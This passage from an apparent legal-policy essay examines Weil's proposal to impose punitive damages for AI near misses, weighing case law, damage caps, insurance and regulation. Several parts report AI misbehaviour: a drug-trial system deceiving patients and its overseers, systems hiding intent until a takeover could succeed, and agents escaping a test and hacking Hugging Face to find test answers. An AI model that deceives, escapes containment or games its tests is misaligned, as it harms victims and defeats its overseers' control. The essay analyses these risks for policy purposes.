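Operating for profit would not by itself put an AI developer within the profit exception, since Exxon was also carrying oil for money. Souter's point was that Exxon had not left Hazelwood in command to increase its profits. A developer could say the same about an accident if it had released the model on schedule after ordinary testing, but not if it had skipped tests to beat a competitor. Ramakrishnan describes a lawsuit of this second kind by the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after, they allege, a chatbot encouraged him. They claim that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety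 evaluation into a week to launch a day before Google. OpenAI replies that it tested the model thoroughly.

The states that Souter cited capped punitive awards even when the defendant had a profit motive. Florida raised its usual 3:1 limit to the greater of 4:1 or $2 million for some defendants who knowingly took dangerous risks for money. Alaska allowed four times the compensation, four times the defendant's gain from the misconduct, or $7 million, whichever was greatest. Under Alaska's rule, a developer that gained $500 million from its misconduct could owe $2 billion. This would match the award in Weil's example only by coincidence, because the amount depends on the company's gain and not on the danger it created. The constitutional limit would also still apply.

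The exception for small losses helps less. In *Mathias v. Accor Economy Lodging* (2003), decided after *State Farm*, a federal appeals court approved $186,000 in punitive damages for each of two motel guests bitten by bedbugs, on compensation of $5,000 each, a ratio of about 37:1. The exception might cover a case in which an AI system stole a few hundred dollars while trying to escape its owner's control. It fits less well when a hundred patients become seriously ill, because they would sue even without the prospect of a large punitive award.

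The detection exception is closest to Weil's reasoning, since a developer whose system causes an uninsurable catastrophe escapes liability just as an undetected wrongdoer does. The economics are the same, but the exception has covered only wrongs that are hard to detect, and such a catastrophe would be easy to detect.

### Whether courts can count harm that did not happen

All the ratios so far compare punitive damages with the injury that occurred. If courts also counted the harm that the developer risked, the ratio for Weil's award would be much lower. He writes that "some precedents" support high ratios, and the most useful one for him is *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993), in which the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages where compensatory damages were $19,000.

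TXO, an oil and gas company, had made a baseless claim against Alliance's rights to a piece of land to pay it lower royalties. The scheme failed, and the $19,000 covered what Alliance had spent fighting it in court. The punitive award was 526 times that sum, but Stevens, writing for three justices, also considered the millions Alliance would have lost if the scheme had succeeded. He borrowed an example from West Virginia's highest court, in which a jury could reasonably award thousands in punitive damages against a man who fires a gun into a crowd and, by luck, breaks only a $10 pair of glasses. In *Gore*, a majority of the Court accepted this way of measuring and put the relevant ratio in *TXO* at no more than 10:1.

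The gunman in *TXO* is a near miss in Weil's sense, except that the harm he risked was not too large to insure. In *Exxon*, Hazelwood tried to rock the grounded tanker off the reef with some 42 million gallons of oil still aboard, and could have spilled millions more. Citing *TXO*, Justice Ginsburg asked whether the size of the risk should raise the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages, "and, if so, by how much?" The majority mentioned the danger in its account of the facts but did not answer her question.

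Weil's formula offers an answer to her second question. In his example, the patients' injuries are $10 million and the expected harm of the catastrophe is $2 billion, so punitive damages of $2 billion have a ratio of almost exactly 1:1 to the total harm. If the court raised the award to $8 billion because the system had only a one-in-four chance of causing the smaller accident, the ratio would be about 4:1. That is more than *Exxon* allows in maritime cases but still within single digits.

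The obstacle is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007). The widow of Jesse Williams, a smoker, had won $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages after her lawyer urged the jury to think of all the other smokers in Oregon who had died. The Court held, 5–4, that a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit. Potential harm may still count, but according to the legal news site JD Supra, the Court meant potential harm to the plaintiff.

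Almost none of the people who would die in an AI catastrophe are parties to the lawsuit. The table shows how much this matters for the $2 billion award. It values each life at $10 million and assumes, in the patients' favor, that the catastrophe would have killed all 100 of them.

| Harm the court counts | Amount | Ratio for a $2 billion award |
|---|---|---|
| The patients' actual injuries | $10 million | 200:1 |
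| Injuries plus the patients' own expected loss in the catastrophe | $12 million | 167:1 |
| Injuries plus the patients' deaths at full value | $1.01 billion | 2:1 |
| Injuries plus everyone's expected loss | $2.01 billion | 1:1 |

*Philip Morris* appears to rule out the last row. The row above it has some support in *TXO*, where Stevens did not discount Alliance's potential loss by the chance that the scheme would fail. But TXO was trying to cause that loss, whereas the developer was trying to run a drug trial and had a 1-in-500 chance of causing a catastrophe. A court is unlikely to treat a 0.2% chance of death as a death. That leaves a ratio of 167:1, which is hardly better than the ratio if the catastrophe is ignored. If the risk is a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, each patient's own expected loss is $10.

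Weil's defenders could try to distinguish *Philip Morris*, where the Court worried that the company had no chance to defend itself against smokers who were not in court, for example by showing that they had known the risks. A near miss has no absent victims, because the catastrophe did not happen. The Court had also warned in *State Farm* that punishing harm to outsiders could lead to "multiple punitive damages awards for the same conduct" (quoted by the law firm Arnold & Porter, 2007), since other plaintiffs can still bring their own suits. Weil's formula is meant to prevent this by giving each plaintiff only a share of the expected harm.

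This argument is respectable, but it does not remove the difficulty. A second jury would not have to accept the first jury's estimate of the risk, so the shares could add up to far more than the whole. The majority in *Philip Morris* also objected to jurors guessing how many people outside the case a defendant had hurt and how badly, and jurors estimating the harm of a hypothetical catastrophe would have to guess at both.

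The ruling does leave another way to raise the catastrophe. In a passage quoted in Troutman's *Bad Faith*, the Court accepted that harm to others can help show that conduct "posed a substantial risk of harm to the general public" and was therefore more reprehensible. The jury may punish the defendant more severely for that reason, but not for the harm to the others itself. Waldman and Hubbard (2008), in *In Honor of Walter O. Weyrauch*, note that the four dissenters found this distinction elusive. It would let the patients' lawyers tell the jury about the catastrophe but probably not ask it to make the developer pay for all the expected deaths.

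The later history of *Philip Morris* gives Weil's argument some support. Oregon's Supreme Court reinstated the full $79.5 million in 2008 on state procedural grounds, and the U.S. Supreme Court dismissed the company's next appeal without ruling on the ratio. A punitive award nearly 100 times the compensatory damages therefore stood, five years after *State Farm*. But the jury had found that the company deceived its customers about a product that killed them, which is far more culpable than the conduct of a careful developer held strictly liable.

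State borders could also limit an award. In *Gore* the Court said that a state may impose punitive damages only to protect its own consumers and economy, so Alabama could not punish BMW for sales that were lawful in other states. Because that ruling concerned conduct in other states, it may not apply fully to a developer that acted unlawfully inside the state. If it does apply, a California court could consider only the danger to Californians, who are about 39 million of the world's eight billion people. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction would then count for about $390 million instead of $80 billion. Congress would not face this limit, since it can legislate for the whole country.

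### Whether anyone could predict the award

Souter wanted even Holmes's "bad man" to know roughly what he risked, and under *Gore* the Constitution requires fair notice. An award based on a one-in-a-million risk is hard to foresee, because experts can easily disagree about the probability by a factor of ten or more. Weil replies that juries need only be right on average.

Rhee, in *A financial economic theory of punitive damages*, argues that the real problem, as the Court recognized in *Exxon*, is the risk of extreme awards, which are rare, unpredictable and large enough to cause financial distress. In his view, the standard economic theory overlooks this risk because it covers only whether punitive damages make up for escaped liability. His criticism fits Weil's proposal closely, because near-miss awards would be rare and enormous by design. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks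 from AI*, expects courts' estimates to be improvised and to vary widely, and suggests that developers might consider good lawyers a safer investment than good safety research.

A better answer than the one about averages is that Weil's developer would know in advance what the jury had to calculate, whereas ordinary punitive damages follow no formula. The developer would also know more about its own system than anyone else. A company that privately put the risk of a $1 trillion disaster at 0.2% could hardly claim to be surprised by a $2 billion award. The argument is weaker for a company that honestly put the risk at one in a million and then faced a jury that disagreed.

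Weil also points out that juries will know more than regulators do, because by the time of trial the system will have failed in a particular way. That should make their estimates more accurate, but it doesn't give the developer notice, because the developer had to decide before the failure.

People who care about predictability can accept large awards based on the value of a life. McMichael (2022), writing with Viscusi, proposed a general limit of 3:1 except when someone is killed or injured. In those cases, the value that regulators place on a life would guide the total damages. The drug-trial patients could benefit from this exception, but it covers people who have been hurt, and a court cannot count the victims of a disaster that never occurred.

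Weil does not expect judges to adopt his proposal on their own. In the AXRP interview, he said that state courts would have to drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, and that the Supreme Court would have to accept that developers had adequate notice. He called this "not totally insuperable" but "pretty unlikely." He added that courts also had not followed Polinsky and Shavell, whom he described as "much more prestigious people than I am." Trout, citing Weil's 2024 draft, also warns that the awards would be unprecedented and might violate due process. Weil has since retitled the paper *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, and the Oregon Law Review is due to publish it in 2027.

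Weil thinks a statute might satisfy the Court's concern about notice by warning developers in advance. A state statute would still be subject to the limits in *State Farm* and *Philip Morris*, because a legislature cannot authorize a punishment that the Constitution forbids.

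## What legislation, insurance or regulation could do

### What a statute can change

A legislature can remove state-law obstacles to near-miss awards, though it cannot lift the due process limit. The largest obstacle is the requirement of malice or recklessness, which Weil expects plaintiffs will be unable to prove in most AI cases.

He may be too pessimistic about the leading developers, whose executives have warned the public about AI for years. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, imagine a plaintiff's lawyer reading those warnings to a jury as proof that the company knew of the danger and went ahead. The company would answer that it discussed the dangers openly and worked to reduce them. And a general warning about AI does not prove that the company knew a particular system might deceive patients in a drug trial. The requirement would probably still defeat many near-miss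 claims unless a statute dropped it.

A legislature would also have to exempt these awards from any cap it has set on punitive damages. When Souter surveyed the states for *Exxon* in 2008, Colorado limited punitive damages to the amount of compensation and Virginia limited them to $350,000. The $2 billion award in Weil's drug-trial example would fall to $10 million under Colorado's rule and, if the 100 patients sued together, to $350,000 under Virginia's, or $3,500 per patient.

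Wrongful death law also needs attention, because in almost every state it ignores the loss to the person who died. Weil pointed out in the AXRP interview that this has an absurd consequence if near-miss awards are meant to bring forward the compensation that a catastrophe would have produced. A quick and painless extinction would produce none, because it would leave no medical bills, pain or bereaved relatives. He doubts that a court would accept that conclusion, but a statute could settle the matter by valuing each life at about $10 million, the figure regulators use.

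A statute could give developers fair notice, as Weil hopes, if it helped them predict the amount of punitive damages. A bare rule that juries may award punitive damages for uninsurable risk would not do that. A better statute would fix the value of a life and the threshold for an uninsurable harm, and explain how to estimate the probability of such a harm. It could also set a large civil penalty for creating the risk, which would give courts applying *Gore* a better comparison for the award than a $1 million fine. If the state collected that penalty itself, the limits on the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would not apply, though the Eighth Amendment would still forbid an excessive fine.

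Getting such a law passed is the harder problem. Weil told Filan that laws making it easier to sue "almost never happen." Legislatures usually change injury law to limit liability, and many of the state legislators he had spoken to were afraid of antagonizing the technology industry. He hopes politicians will at some point seriously consider banning or pausing AI development, which would make liability look moderate. A serious accident might lead them to do so, but a statute passed afterward would come too late to give notice to the developer involved.

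### When there is no near miss

Weil told Filan that near-miss awards could work without any developer ever paying one, as long as developers expected to face them. For the awards to influence its decision to deploy a system, a developer must therefore believe that a small accident is likely to come before a catastrophe.

An example from Ramakrishnan shows how much depends on that belief. A developer with $5 billion in assets faces a 2% risk of causing $200 billion of harm, and can choose among three safety programs to reduce it. The last three columns add the cost of each program to the developer's expected losses under different rules:

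| Safety program | Cost | Remaining risk | Total under strict liability | Total under negligence | Total under strict liability with near-miss awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $60 million | $2,060 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $75 million | $1,075 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $200 million | $405 million |

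The comprehensive program is best for society, since it costs $150 million more than the advanced one and prevents another $800 million of expected harm. The negligence column therefore shows the result if courts accept only this program as reasonable care. The last column shows the result if a near miss is certain to come first and the award equals the expected harm.

Under strict liability the developer chooses the basic program, because it cannot lose more than $5 billion however much harm it does. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives a better incentive, since a careful developer can escape liability and stay in business. But on his own figures the incentive is too weak, because the comprehensive program costs $190 million more than the basic one and saves the developer at most $50 million. Courts could get the developer to choose the advanced program by accepting that program as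 reasonable care, but the risk would then be five times higher than necessary.

Near-miss awards no longer make the comprehensive program the cheapest if a near miss is very unlikely to come first. If the chance is only 1%, a court would have to multiply the award by 100 to collect the expected harm on average, which makes it $20 billion even for a developer with the comprehensive program. The developer has only $5 billion, so the awards would cost it about $50 million on average whichever program it chose, and the basic program would be the cheapest again.

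Filan worried that very capable systems might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it. A more patient system than the one in Weil's drug trial might do nothing suspicious until it could succeed. Weil replied that some takeover attempts would fail, and that even if one system gave no warning, a slightly different one probably would. He conceded that he did not know how likely this was. In *The limits of liability*, he accepts that his mechanism fails for risks that are unlikely to produce warnings.

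According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. This is good evidence that present systems produce near misses, but weaker evidence about their successors, which may be better at avoiding detection.

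Developers could also prevent the small accidents without removing the large risk. In the drug trial, the company might have a human check every consent form. That would protect the patients, but it would not make the system more honest with its overseers about anything else. Weil's elasticity term is meant to concentrate the awards on injuries that share a cause with the catastrophe, but it only divides the damages among injuries that occur. Weil worries about this kind of gaming, though he sees no strong reason to think it likely. But a developer would have a strong incentive to do it if a consent check costing a few thousand dollars could avoid a $2 billion award.

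### Charging for the risk in advance

The government could charge developers a fee before any accident happens. Trout, who calls near-miss awards a "very oblique and noisy signal," wants the government to act as insurer of last resort. Every developer training a model above a certain size would have to join the program and pay a fee for each training run, based on its risk. For the drug-trial system, a fee equal to the expected harm would be $2 billion, whether or not any patient fell ill. The limits on punitive damages would not apply, because the developer would be paying for insurance rather than for a wrong.

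Someone would still have to estimate the risk. Trout proposes regularly surveying experts, including the developers, with the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that pays people more for answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. In theory, a respondent who expects most others to be honest does best by being honest too. Developers would have a reason to understate the risk, so Trout would include more independent experts than developers and might ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee. Even if this produces honest estimates, they could be badly wrong.

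The fee must also reward safety. Trout criticizes the old fees for insuring American nuclear plants, which depended on a plant's maximum power output and so gave its operator no reason to run it more carefully. His own fee could have the same fault, because he recommends basing it on the computing power used in training, adjusted for algorithmic efficiency. In the AXRP interview, Weil had already raised this objection to taxes on AI. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, but two models of the same size can pose very different dangers. Trout mentions individualized fees, which would solve the problem if anyone could reliably assess each system before its release, but Weil doubts that anyone can.

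Trout acknowledges that no government could pay out after human extinction. For that risk, his program amounts to a tax, and he would spend some of the proceeds on safety research.

Trout later turned to private insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) recommends requiring the major developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a specialized mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Each developer would then have a financial interest in the others' safety. Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement with an insurer that it alone owned, since the developer would just be insuring itself. He now works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund the research.

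Insurance of this kind would put a price on larger accidents than any single policy now covers, but its capacity is limited. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, filed for four nonprofits in November 2026, cites a warning from Anthropic to investors, made the same month, that the harm from an AI catastrophe might exceed what the entire insurance industry could underwrite. For harm beyond that limit, only a public fee or something like Weil's awards would make developers pay for the risk.

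Congress dealt with a similar ceiling for nuclear power in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which required operators to buy insurance, limited their liability to the insured amount and left the public to bear the rest. According to Weil, Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung suggested in 2024 that this might be a good model for AI. Weil replied that the model makes sense only if the purpose of liability is to compensate victims. Regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so they can protect the public even if the operator does not bear the worst risks. No one knows how to write rules that would make highly capable AI safe, so he wants developers to keep bearing those risks.

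### Regulation and private oversight

Besides disagreeing about nuclear insurance, van der Merwe and his co-authors thought tort law should mostly fill gaps until the government set up proper regulation, whereas Weil wants it to have the central role. He argues that regulators also have to estimate the risk to decide how strict to be, and with less information than a jury would have. Rules can make companies adopt known precautions, but a company that expects to pay for its risks also has a reason to look for new ones. If Congress does regulate, Weil wants the statute to say expressly that it does not displace lawsuits.

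Ramakrishnan has since moved further toward regulation. In September 2024 he wrote in the Wall Street Journal that detailed rules might be premature and that the country should build on tort law instead. By 2026 he thought that highly dangerous capabilities were emerging and independent oversight was urgently needed. His main objection to liability is that it discourages companies from investigating their own products. If a developer tests for a danger and finds it, the results are evidence that the developer knew about the danger, which can expose it to punitive damages.

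Weil's reform would not remove the incentive to avoid testing. Without the recklessness requirement, a developer's test results would no longer decide whether it owed punitive damages, but they could still raise the jury's estimate of the risk. Weil would hold developers to what they should have known, but plaintiffs would struggle to prove what a test would have found if nobody ran it.

Ramakrishnan would keep punitive damages, because compensation alone can deter too little. He suggests that legislatures consider extra damages for particular failures, such as not looking for harms, not disclosing them, or not hiring independent evaluators. In catastrophic cases, these could also apply to a developer that omitted a precaution its competitors took. Such awards would be easier to defend under *Gore* than those Weil proposes, since the developer would know exactly how to avoid them and would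 be at fault for failing to. But they would not necessarily grow with the size of the risk, and Ramakrishnan doubts they would be enough without regulation.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes reducing the role of the courts. The government would license private bodies to set safety standards and audit the developers that chose to join. In return, those developers could not be sued when other people misused their models. Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone, whose providers are not generally liable for their customers' crimes. He also objects that juries award very different sums for similar harms, and that only about half of the money paid in tort cases reaches the victims.

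Ball's proposal conflicts with Weil's only in some cases. The protection covers only misuse by others, and Ball accepts that a developer should probably be liable if its model escapes from a test and starts defrauding people, which Weil would count as a near miss. A developer would also lose the protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The proposals would conflict if, for example, a terrorist used a certified model in a failed attempt to build a biological weapon. Weil would want the developer to pay for the risk, while Ball would protect it unless one of those exceptions applied.

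### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, over roughly two and a half days. OpenAI said the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to the test.

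This looks like a clear near miss, but it might not produce an award. The direct victims were Hugging Face and possibly the customers whose data the agents reached. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, while OpenAI said the incident had not affected customer data. If the main loss was the cost of investigating the attack and securing the system, Hugging Face may have no claim. Ramakrishnan writes that tort law currently offers no remedy when an AI model enters a database without damaging it and the owner has to spend money on protection. Without a valid claim for compensation, there would be no punitive damages. Strict liability would not fill this gap, because it only removes the need to prove fault, and the obstacle here is the type of loss. A court or legislature would first have to give the owner a right to sue for that loss.

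If Hugging Face had a claim, a jury applying Weil's formula would have to estimate the harm that agents with these skills might have done to a hospital or a power grid, based on what OpenAI should have known before the test. The agents' narrow goal would support a low estimate if OpenAI had good reason to expect it. Other allegations would support a higher one. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards for such experiments, missed or ignored earlier signs of escape, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. The elasticity would probably be high, since better containment would have protected Hugging Face and everyone else.

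Those allegations, if proved, might also establish recklessness under existing law. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that every major AI lab faces this challenge and that the company had strengthened its safeguards. Even if a jury found OpenAI reckless, the usual limits would keep the award small. Assuming the cleanup cost $2 million, a 9:1 ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would allow $18 million in punitive damages.

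California's suit, filed on November 16, instead accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance. Xinhua reports that the state wants restitution, the surrender of any resulting profits, $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and court orders to stop the practices and remove the danger. Neither the complaint's title nor the two news accounts mention punitive damages. Reaching the $2 billion in Weil's example would take 800,000 of the $2,500 penalties, so the total would depend heavily on how the court counted violations. Surrendering profits could cost OpenAI more, but the amount would reflect what the company gained rather than the danger it created.

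The nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX four days earlier, asking for an injunction. The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which does not allow damages, punitive or otherwise. Under that law, a court could order the companies to change how they develop AI, but it could not make them pay for catastrophes they had risked.
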